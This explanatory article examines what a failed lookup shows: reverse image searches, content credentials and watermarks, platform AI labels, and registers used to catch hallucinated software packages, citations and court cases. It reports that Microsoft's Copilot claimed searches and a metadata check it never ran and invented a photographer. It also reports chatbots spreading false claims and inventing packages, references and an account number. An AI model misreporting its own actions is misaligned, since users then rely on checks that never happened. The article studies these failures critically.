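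Most searches found something. Searching for 95 pictures over seven days from three locations could have produced 1,995 pages of exact matches, and the statistical analysis covers 1,827 of them. The other 168, about 8%, may be searches that found nothing or that failed for technical reasons. If so, a no-prior-record flag would have been raised on at most about one in twelve searches for these known falsehoods. This low rate is unsurprising because fact-checkers tend to choose pictures that have already spread, and a genuine photo with a false caption often has an earlier copy.

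The quality of the results changed over time. Lin and colleagues gave each page a score that rewards debunking and penalises repetition, with more weight on higher ranks:

score = sum of x·(n − r + 1) over all ranks r, divided by n(n + 1)/2,

where n is the number of results and x is 10 for a debunking page, −10 for a repetition and 0 for anything else. A page of ten results with one debunking article at the top and nothing else of relevance scores 100/55, or about 1.8. The average for exact matches was −0.59, slightly on the side of the falsehood.

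Scores rose at first, peaked about seven to ten days after the fact-check, and then levelled off or fell. Lin and colleagues attribute the low early scores to data voids, Boyd and Golebiewski's term for topics on which a search engine has little credible material to return. When a false picture first spreads, nobody has investigated it yet, so the pages that repeat the claim have little competition. The rise was modest. For exact matches, the fitted curve rises by about 0.8 points between the first day and the peak. But the first search took place the day after a fact-check appeared, so the study left out the earliest period, when credible material should be scarcest.

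Searches returned better results for AI-generated pictures than for genuine photos with false captions, averaging 2.17 against −1.78 on the exact-match pages. After the researchers controlled for other factors, the difference was statistically significant only for visual matches. The researchers suggest this is because fact-checkers watch closely for AI fakes and because AI pictures from that time had features that made them easier to recognise. The second reason may not apply to newer image generators.

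We can't tell from these results how often a miss means a fake, because every picture in the study was already known to be misleading and there were no ordinary genuine photos for comparison. A study of that question would have to collect new pictures, search for each one immediately, and establish later which were real.

### When a chatbot does the searching

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, which adds a step where a search can fail. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven AI models ten genuine, widely published news photos and asked where and when each photo was taken, and who took it. Of 280 answers, 14 were right on all three. The best model, GPT-5, got all three right just over a quarter of the time.

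According to Columbia Journalism Review, most of the models described the picture in words and searched for that description instead of matching fingerprints. A description can fit many different photos. One model was given a photo of a kitchen with a collapsed ceiling after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, and attributed it to the shelling of Ukrainian cities because there was a picture of a similar kitchen in Kharkiv. Another misidentified a photo of the 2024 Valencia floods as Venice, partly because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

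Every model also labelled at least one of the genuine photos as AI-generated. For GPT-5, one of these was a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza. The reasons given in its answer were that a thorough search had not found the image at reputable news outlets or photo agencies, and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in press coverage. News outlets had published the photo, but the model had failed to find it. Its argument closely matches Full Fact's advice and would have been reasonable if the search had worked.

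A chatbot may sometimes report a search that it never ran. Microsoft's Copilot said it had run a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar through Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex and had read the file's metadata. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Copilot had run none of these searches, and the file was a screenshot with no such metadata. Anyone using a chatbot's "no matches found" as evidence should therefore run the search separately.

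Some claims that an earlier copy exists are also false. Grok, X's chatbot, helped spread the story that the Boston protest footage dated from 2017 by repeating it many times. BBC Verify traced the claim to a proposed note on X by an "experimental AI contributor". The note linked to three pages about protests in 2017, none of which showed that the footage was old.

The models in the Tow Center's test are now more than a year old, and newer ones may search better. Google has also been moving AI answers closer to its image search. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* that a Lens button in the image results now leads to an AI answer. Hunter found that such tools increasingly describe a scene before establishing whether the exact picture appears elsewhere. Google's AI Mode confidently named the wrong place for the Donetsk photo.

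Recent models are more useful for locating a photo that has no earlier copy. In Postma and Ramalho's October 2026 test, the best models placed more than half of the 52 unpublished photos within 25 kilometres of the true location, and several placed at least ten within one kilometre. A fact-checker can then compare the photo with satellite images of the place, as BBC Verify did with the chemical plant. A match makes the photo more credible, although an AI-generated image can also show a real place.

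## What does a missing content credential or watermark show?

Content credentials and AI watermarks put evidence of a picture's origin in the picture itself, whereas a reverse image search relies on copies elsewhere on the web. A content credential is a signed statement, usually stored in the file, of how somebody made and edited the picture. An AI watermark is a faint pattern that an image generator adds to its output. When a check finds neither, a viewer may suspect a fake because no credential proves the picture's origin, or assume the picture is real because no watermark proves that AI generated it.

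### How a credential is made and checked

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the standard for content credentials. Suppose a press photographer's camera supports it. In its explainer, C2PA describes roughly these steps:

1. The camera writes down statements about the photo, such as when and where it was taken.
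2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code that changes if anybody alters even one pixel.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key and stores the signed package, called a manifest, in the file.
4. If the photographer crops the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program records the crop and signs again.

A checking program looks for a manifest, verifies that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and compares the hash in the manifest with a new hash of the image, according to the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026).

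A file with no manifest fails at the start of the check, which therefore provides no information about the file. A hash mismatch is more informative because it shows that the image has changed since it was signed, though the cause may be harmless, such as a website compressing its pictures. An alert should therefore distinguish a missing credential from a broken one.

Even an image with a valid credential may be AI-generated, since a generator can sign a truthful statement that it made the image. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard for letting signers exclude part of the file from the hash, because later changes to that part go undetected.

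Removing a credential is easy, because a screenshot creates a new file without the manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the design does not protect against complete removal. Its partial remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest online and link the picture to it through a watermark or a fingerprint. Checking the picture then requires looking up that copy, which can fail if nobody stored one or if the link is damaged.

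### How a watermark differs

Google's SynthID watermark is a pattern that people can't see but a detector can measure. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that the detector for such a watermark calculates how likely a match this strong would be if the picture had no watermark. The paper calls AI watermarks the functional opposite of digital signatures, because a signature should break when somebody alters the file, while a watermark should survive.

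In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a picture that appeared to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The picture had spread on Reddit and X through screenshots, but the watermark survived, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The first screenshot would have removed a content credential. Skilled attackers can still remove watermarks, though, and Young and colleagues cite methods that do so almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

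Talk Android's *It's official* reports that OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs are also adopting SynthID. Google counts more than 100 billion marked images and videos, but the share of AI content that is marked can't be calculated without knowing how many AI images and videos exist. Techlicious warns that unflagged content may still be AI-generated, because many tools add no mark.

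The detector must also cover the generator that made the content. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, an undated help page, said that its chatbot Gemini could recognise only content from Google's own tools, although other companies had started to use SynthID. Gemini could therefore miss a watermark in an OpenAI image. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) used OpenAI's own checking tool, which found the watermark in the photo.

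### The value of absence depends on coverage

The likelihood ratio from the earlier sections shows how much a missing mark should change anybody's mind. For a missing credential,

odds of a fake after the check = odds before × (1 − a) / (1 − r),

where a is the share of fakes that carry a credential when somebody checks them, and r is the same share for authentic photos. For a missing watermark, the multiplier is (1 − w) / (1 − f), where w is the share of AI pictures in which the detector finds a watermark and f is the share of authentic photos in which it wrongly finds one.

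The figures below are illustrative and assume that one picture in five is an AI-made fake, that fakes never carry credentials, and that the detector never finds a watermark in an authentic photo.

| Result of the check | Coverage | Odds of a fake multiplied by | Probability of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | 5% of authentic photos have one | 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 | 21% |
| No credential | 95% of authentic photos have one | 1/0.05 = 20 | 83% |
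| No watermark | 5% of AI pictures have one | 0.95 | 19% |
| No watermark | 95% of AI pictures have one | 0.05 | 1% |

Coverage, r, is the share of pictures that still have the mark when a viewer sees them. If every camera signed its photos but only one credential in ten survived uploading, r would be 10% and the multiplier only 1.11.

Some AI companies attach credentials to their pictures, so a isn't always zero, and a missing credential can even be evidence that a picture is authentic. If 10% of AI pictures and 1% of authentic photos carried one, the multiplier would be 0.90/0.99, or 0.91, which is very slight evidence of authenticity. For deliberate fakes, a is probably close to zero, because the faker has a strong reason to remove the credential.

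High coverage disadvantages people without a supporting camera. In the 95% example, one in six pictures without a credential is authentic. Young and colleagues worry particularly about citizens who film human rights abuses without access to such tools. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. It explains that credentials are optional and that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has one. But Susser and colleagues point out that a checker who wanted to deter people from removing credentials would have to treat their absence as suspicious, which makes sense only if nearly all content has them. C2PA's caution seems right for now because credentials are still rare.

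### How many pictures carry a credential

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its photos, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Young et al., 2026), which also lists newer models by Nikon and Canon and Google's Pixel 10 phone. But few of the images readers see on news websites have credentials. *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly check of such sites by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, covered 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries on 1 November 2026. Only 0.54% of them, about 40, had a C2PA credential. If all 40 were authentic photos, a missing credential on such a site would multiply the odds that an image is fake by about 1.005.

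The images with credentials probably weren't all photos. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists the signers of the 15 credentials found in July, when the share was 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, although Adobe's signature can cover an edited photograph. One of the 15 images had changed after signing, and another had an expired certificate.

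The November check also gives a rough idea of how much metadata websites remove. Only 9.9% of the images had any IPTC metadata, the older unsigned fields for captions, credits and rights. If nearly all of the photos started with these fields, about nine in ten lost them before publication, though the true loss may be smaller because some pictures never had any. IPTC's *About Metawatch* attributes the removal to publishers and content delivery networks, the companies that store and serve copies of a website's pictures. Cloudflare, one of these networks, has offered customers a setting to preserve credentials since early 2025 (PetaPixel, *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet*, 2025). Social media sites also routinely strip metadata, and *C2PA Investigations* (2025) mentions privacy as a key issue there.

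New laws mostly concern AI output. China adopted rules in September 2025 that require both visible labels and hidden metadata, with penalties for removing them. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. In January 2026, Young and colleagues reported that this duty and similar ones for AI providers under California's AI Transparency Act would start in August 2026. By their account, the California law would also require large platforms to detect provenance data and, where feasible, preserve it, starting in January 2027. Camera and phone makers would have to offer signing as an option from January 2028. On that timetable, the share of AI images that carry a watermark should rise well before the share of authentic photos that carry a credential, so a missing watermark would become informative sooner than a missing credential. These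 laws may not reach people who run a generator on their own computer.

### When a platform shows no label

Most people never check for a mark themselves and see only the label that a social media platform shows them. A label can be missing because the image or video has no mark, or because the platform didn't read the mark. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

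Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The last column below applies the measured rates to a feed in which one picture in five is AI-generated, assuming platforms never label authentic photos.

| Platform | AI posts labelled | Probability that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 8% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 8% |
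| YouTube | about 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | about one third | 14% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 18% |

A missing label is therefore almost no evidence that content on Instagram was made without AI, but it is moderate evidence on LinkedIn. The LinkedIn figure is optimistic for deliberate fakes, because a faker can choose a generator that adds no mark.

Many of the failures came from incompatible formats, which can leave the same picture labelled on one site and unlabelled on another. IPTC explains that Meta AI marks its pictures with an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA credentials. Instagram seems to read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only the credentials. Pinterest reads both but missed Google's more complex version of the credential.

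### Errors by the detector

Detectors can also report no watermark when one is present. In July 2026, Lead Stories (2026) gave Gemini an image without a watermark and then, in the same chat, a video that had one. Gemini reported no watermark in the video. The fault was probably in how the chatbot passed on the detector's results, and Lead Stories recommended starting a new chat for each item. The Intercept (2026) got inconsistent results in January 2026 when it checked a picture that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported that Google's AI tools had altered the picture, but in a third test it reported that the picture was not made with Google's AI.

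The opposite error makes authentic photos look fake. In an investigation published on 21 October 2026, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Full Fact sensibly calls the images only "apparently real". According to Google's help page, a detection can mean that Google's AI edited only part of a picture. Young and colleagues note that photo apps sometimes apply AI touch-ups without the user realising, so a politician could sincerely deny using AI and be wrong. We also can't calculate a false-positive rate from five cases without knowing how many authentic photos the detector passed.

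Such false alarms hardly affect what a missing watermark means. If the detector finds watermarks in half of AI pictures, raising its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 5% changes the multiplier for finding no watermark only from 0.50 to 0.53. The multiplier for finding one falls from 500 to 10.

### How people judge unlabelled pictures

Labelling some AI pictures can make unlabelled pictures seem slightly more believable. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photos and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. A label lowered an AI picture's rating by about 0.09, while seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled pictures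 by 0.019.

That small rise was 0.024 for real photos and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, and the second figure was not statistically significant. The rise isn't necessarily a mistake, because the labels may mainly have reassured people about real photos, but the study was too small to establish a difference between the two kinds of image.

Results from larger experiments are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, also found that labelling only some AI content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect.

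People may also take a missing AI label as a sign that the claim an image illustrates is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people and found that labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images but increased belief in false claims illustrated with human-made images. This mistake would make an old crowd photo with a new date more believable, since even a perfect labelling system would leave it unlabelled.

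Other viewers suspect that real images are AI-generated. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed news articles to 2,870 British adults and found that many believed a genuine news agency photo was synthetic. Participants who thought a photo was synthetic were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photo was authentic.

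## Can a failed lookup expose something a model made up?

A missing entry in a register can be much stronger evidence than a missing content credential. When a model recommends a software package or cites a journal article, its answer implies that the package or article exists. Public registers list most genuine packages and articles, so a failed lookup is evidence against the answer itself.

An invented item will rarely have an entry, so the likelihood ratio for a failed lookup is about

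1 / (share of genuine items that the lookup misses).

The table gives the probability that an item without an entry is invented. The base rates are close to recent estimates, and the miss rates are illustrative.

| Share of all items that are invented | Lookup misses 1 genuine item in 1,000 | Lookup misses 1 genuine item in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, as for packages that recent models name | 98% | 45% |
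| 0.3%, as for references in biomedical papers | 75% | 6% |

Some published estimates of how often models invent things were too high because the researchers' lookups missed too many genuine items.

### How the check works

A program that checks references first splits each entry into authors, title, year and identifiers. The identifier is often a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for an article. The program then normalises the text, for example by ignoring capitalisation and stray punctuation, and searches for it.

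*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a careful version of the search. If the reference has a DOI, the program looks it up and compares the registered title with the cited one. It then tries any preprint number and finally searches two large indexes by title. The program scores the similarity of two titles by how many characters differ. A score of at least 85% counts as a match and one between 50% and 85% as a partial match. Two titles that differ only in one key word, such as "medicine" for "education", can score highly, so a match also requires a counterpart for every important word.

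When no record reaches 50%, the result is "not found" if every lookup finished and "not checked" if a server failed to answer.

Package names need a stricter match rule than references. A reference with one wrong letter in its title usually points to a real article, but an installer fetches exactly the name it receives. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found 104 package names that five different models all invented, and 54 of them were one character away from a registered package. A rule that allowed one-character differences would have accepted those 54 invented names.

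### Software packages

Developers usually install Python packages from a register called PyPI and JavaScript packages from one called npm. Both are nearly ideal for exposing made-up package names, because a standard install command fails if the register has no package of that name.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) used lookups to find made-up packages in 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. About half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

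Package names can't be read reliably from Python code, because the code names modules, and a module can have a different name from its package. For instance, "import yaml" loads a module from the package PyYAML. The researchers therefore took names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. They compared these names with lists of all registered packages from 10 January 2024. Of 2.23 million package references, 440,445 (19.7%) were on neither list. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all of them from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for open ones.

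Spracklen and colleagues also tested other explanations for the missing Python names. Only 0.17% belonged to packages that had since been deleted from PyPI. Typing errors could explain some of the 13.4% that were within two characters of a real name, but nearly half of all the missing names were at least six characters away from any real one. Of the missing names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, which would not help a user who had asked for Python.

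Asking the model again is a poor substitute for the lookup, because it often repeats an invented name. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models without a tool for looking up names. The share of invented package names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among leading ones. Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the 100,896 package names it produced.

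Churilov's earlier versions of the study had reported higher rates, between 4.6% and 6.1%, because they relied on package lists from 2025 and counted correct module names as inventions. In November 2026 he checked the names against the live registers. A name counted as absent only if two separate methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer, since anybody can register an invented name afterwards. These are the results for the 3,445 different names that the earlier versions had flagged:

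| What the flagged name was | Names |
|---|---|
| Invented | 2,282 |
| A piece of code that the program mistook for a package name | 696 |
| A name that the register's rules do not allow | 231 |
| A package that already existed when the model answered | 161 |
| The correct module name of a real package | 54 |
| Unclear | 21 |

Only about two thirds of the flags were right, even with nearly complete registers. Most of the wrong flags came from errors in extracting or normalising the names, and a smaller number came from out-of-date lists. Python's standard library can also cause false flags, because its modules come with the language and need no package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) shows that failing to exclude these modules raises the measured hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%, averaged over eight models.

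### Scholarly references

No index lists every scholarly work, and the large ones often lack theses, workshop papers and technical reports. A lookup is therefore more likely to fail for a genuine reference than for a genuine package.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and shows how far careful searching can reduce the number of failed lookups. A first title search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, lowered this to 2.33%, and re-extracting garbled titles lowered it to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

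The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, before language models came into wide use, so the researchers treated that share as the normal failure rate and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in a large archive of biomedical papers, 0.39% on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law. The researchers estimate that these collections and a fourth, bioRxiv, gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They assume that ordinary failures have not become more common since 2022, and their method can't identify which references are invented.

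Other audits confirm the trend by identifying individual fabrications. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise an audit from The Lancet, which found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

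Reviewers and editors miss many invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

### False alarms on real references

Automatic checkers catch more, but they also flag many real works. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand. 71 references were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong authors, faulty DOIs and works that nobody could find. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

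| Checker | Problems caught, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 28% | 47% |

Nearly a third of the references in this test had problems, so precision was higher than it would be in ordinary use. If only 0.3% of references were invented and RefChecker performed equally well, about one flag in 175 would be for an invented reference. The test covered three documents, and one of them supplied 26 of the 33 problems, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other papers. But false alarms are clearly too common for a journal to reject flagged papers automatically.

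İlter's first attempt shows how badly such a check can go wrong. In January 2026 he reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on AI were "phantoms" that led to no real work. After a reader's question, he repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and the rate fell to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012.

None of the 939 original phantoms was a fabrication. The first program often lost the space between a DOI and the words after it, looked up the combined string, and recorded the identifier as invented when the lookup failed. Another 208 phantoms matched no reference in the source files and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

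The improved lookup still detected fabrications poorly. It initially classed 49 references as "not found" or as having another work's identifier, but only five of these were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real articles. İlter calls most of the 13 "chimeric", meaning that they combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One reference to a paper about a method called Self-Refine had invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the end of the title, but its preprint number was correct, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm the reference.

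Comparing authors is of limited help because it works only if the title search has found the right article. In İlter's audit, it flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, and people had to read the suspicious entries.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, needed similar manual work to check papers on computing education. Their programs flagged 464 references as suspicious, about half because a title search returned nothing and the rest because the listed authors seemed wrong. Manual searches confirmed that 30 were fabricated, so about 15 in 16 flags were false alarms. At the field's main conference, confirmed cases rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

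Errors at this stage can lose authors a publication. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, because they cited works that did not exist. Its organisers used an automatic checker, but experts reviewed every flagged citation before any papers were rejected, which was essential given the tools' false-positive rates.

### Court cases and document numbers

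Court filings allow a similar check. A citation to a published US case normally gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so a reader can open that page and see whether the named case is there. If the page has a different case, the citation is wrong, although somebody may only have mistyped the volume number. Failing to find a case on a free website is weaker evidence, because the site may lack unpublished or very recent decisions.

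Lawyers don't always check whether the cases an AI cites exist. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases they had believed were real. The problem has continued. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 New York Times report in which a top law firm said AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. They also point out that legal filings lack checking systems comparable to those for science.

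Looking up document numbers can expose a fake picture in the same way. In July 2026, social media users shared an image of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hugging the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Early versions had the text "Case No.: A-2014-017 Document No.: D-2014-0831", as if the photo came from an official investigation. For *Fact Check*, a September article on the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) searched for both numbers in the US Justice Department's Epstein Library, which holds nearly 3.5 million pages. Neither number appeared there or in a Google search of US government websites.

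A document from the released files should be in the library, so this failed lookup is much more informative than an image search that finds nothing. But it discredits only the supposed source, since somebody could print false numbers on a real photo. Malashenko also had separate evidence about the image itself, because Google's detector found a SynthID watermark in an early version. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check*, likewise reports both a watermark and numbers that matched no record for a picture of Epstein with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

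Each file in the library has a number that readers can use to verify it, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) on a fake video, but a genuine file can disappear. Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, found that file EFTA00000468, which showed photos of Donald Trump among others, was on the website on 19 December 2025 and gone the next day. People who had downloaded it still had copies. Anyone who checked only the official site on 20 December would have found no record of the file, so a checker should also search archived copies.

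### Facts that appear only once

Many of the things a model can make up are of kinds that no register covers. A possible alternative is to flag any factual claim that isn't in the model's training data. Kalai and Vempala's work helps explain when that could succeed.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* studies "arbitrary" facts, which nobody can work out from a general rule. One example is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If the training data does not mention the lunch, the model cannot tell the true sentence from thousands of similar false ones.

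Their main result, leaving out the constants, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The share of facts seen once is the Good–Turing estimate again, applied to facts in training documents instead of tool calls in a log. One correction is small if plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber true facts, and the other shrinks as the training data grows.

The result needs several conditions:

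- The model is calibrated, so that claims it produces with a given probability are about equally common in real text.
- The training documents are independent draws from the same source. Each contains at most one such fact, and none contains an error.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- No fact missing from the training data is far more likely than the other missing ones.

Suppose a model learns from a million documents with one fact each, and 200,000 of the facts occur only once. About 20% of the facts in future documents will then be new. A calibrated model has to match that rate, so about 20% of its claims will also be absent from its training data. But it can't separate the true ones from the false ones. If there are a thousand plausible falsehoods for every true claim, nearly all of that 20% will be false.

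This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text, and Kalai and Vempala note that this later training can reduce hallucinations while making the model less well calibrated. For example, a model that doesn't guess about lunches no longer imitates the text it learned from.

The result also does not explain invented references. Most articles are mentioned in many places, including other papers, indexes and their authors' websites, so references should rarely appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all.

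In their simplified setting, a claim's absence from the training data would be an almost perfect sign that it was false. In real use, however, a user's prompt or a web search can supply true facts that the training data lacks. A model can also use a rule to work out truths that nobody may have written down, such as that 572 is less than 120,523. And a checker would have to match claims by meaning, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

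### Unseen wording

Existing tools for tracing a model's output mostly match exact words. Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released one such tool, OLMoTrace, in 2025. It searches the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of the institute's OLMo models and highlights passages in an answer that appear there word for word.

Other researchers measure novelty using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), by Merrill, Smith and Elazar, compared text from the Pythia models with text written by people. For runs of more than four tokens, a smaller share of the runs in the models' text was absent from the training data than in the human text. A detector that flagged unseen five-token runs would therefore have flagged the human text more often.

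A rough calculation shows why new wording is common. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ different five-word sequences. Even if only one in a million makes sense, 10¹⁴ remain, and five trillion words of training data could contain at most 5% of them. The share of new sequences in an ordinary text is much lower than 95% because writers reuse common phrases, but any long original text will contain many sequences that are not in the training data.

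Whether a claim is true also has little to do with whether its wording has appeared before. An accurate summary of yesterday's meeting is likely to contain sentences nobody has written before, while "The company was founded in Berlin in 1987" may consist entirely of familiar phrases and still be false. A match found by OLMoTrace can lead a reader to a useful source, but that source may use the same words about a different company.

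Wording is also a poor guide to intent. When Anthropic's shop model told customers to pay into a hallucinated account, it could have used the same sentence as an honest shopkeeper with a real account. A checker would do better to look up the account details. Many other claims can't be looked up. Zhao and colleagues point out that there is no equivalent of a citation index for factual statements in policy memos or clinical notes.

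## How can novelty be scored when exact matching is too strict?

Exact matching works for package names and account numbers, but it counts nearly every long text, photograph or full set of tool-call arguments as new. A detector can instead measure how far an item is from the record and flag it when the distance exceeds a threshold. Exact matching is the special case with a threshold of zero.

The program first has to turn each item into numbers. In this invented example, an agent pays consultants' invoices and logs two numbers for each, the hours billed and the amount in hundreds of euros.

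| Invoice | Hours | Amount (hundreds of euros) |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | 3 | 3 |
| In the record | 4 | 6 |
| In the record | 6 | 4 |
| In the record | 7 | 7 |
| New invoice A | 8 | 8 |
| New invoice B | 2 | 8 |

Neither new invoice has an exact match, and both are for €800. But A's hourly rate is €100, which is consistent with the record, while B's is €400.

### Distance to the nearest stored items

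The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the new item to its k-th nearest neighbour in the record:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest stored item. With k = 1, A's neighbour is (7, 7), at a distance of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. B's neighbour is (4, 6), at √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, so B scores twice as high.

A larger k protects against stray items in the record. If the company had once paid a fraudulent invoice of €800 for two hours, B would score 0 with k = 1 but still 2.83 with k = 2.

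Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied this score to images. They took embeddings from a late layer of an image classifier and used k = 50 for a record of 50,000 pictures. Scaling every embedding to length one was essential, because the unscaled embeddings of normal pictures tended to be longer than those of new ones and could be far apart even when the pictures showed similar things.

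### Distance to an average

The Mahalanobis distance compares a new item with the average of the stored ones and takes account of how they vary:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. Here μ = (5, 5), and Σ has 2.5 on its diagonal and 1.5 elsewhere. The stored invoices therefore have a variance of 4 along the line where hours and amount rise together, but a variance of only 1 at right angles to it.

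Both new invoices are a straight-line distance of √18, or about 4.2, from the mean. A deviates entirely along the direction of large variance, so D² = 18/4 = 4.5. B deviates entirely at right angles to that direction, so D² = 18/1 = 18.

When the normal data has several classes, such as cats and dogs, the score uses the closest class mean. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced this version for neural networks, with one covariance matrix for all classes. Scoring an item requires only the means and the matrix, not a search of the whole record. The method can also add a legitimate new class without retraining the network, by computing the new mean and updating the matrix.

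The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that this assumption fails in many image models. There, images with short embeddings got low novelty scores whether or not they came from the normal source, so even an all-black image could pass as normal. Scaling the embeddings to length one consistently improved detection across 44 models.

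### Low density

A density model estimates how thickly normal items cluster around each point. It gives probability per unit of length, area or volume, and the detector flags points where this density is low. For a two-dimensional Gaussian,

p(x) = exp(−D²/2) / (2π√det Σ).

The determinant of Σ is 4, so the formula gives 0.0084 for A and 0.0000098 for B, about 850 times lower. A single Gaussian always ranks items in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. Pictures need a more flexible model, usually a neural network that learns the density from examples.

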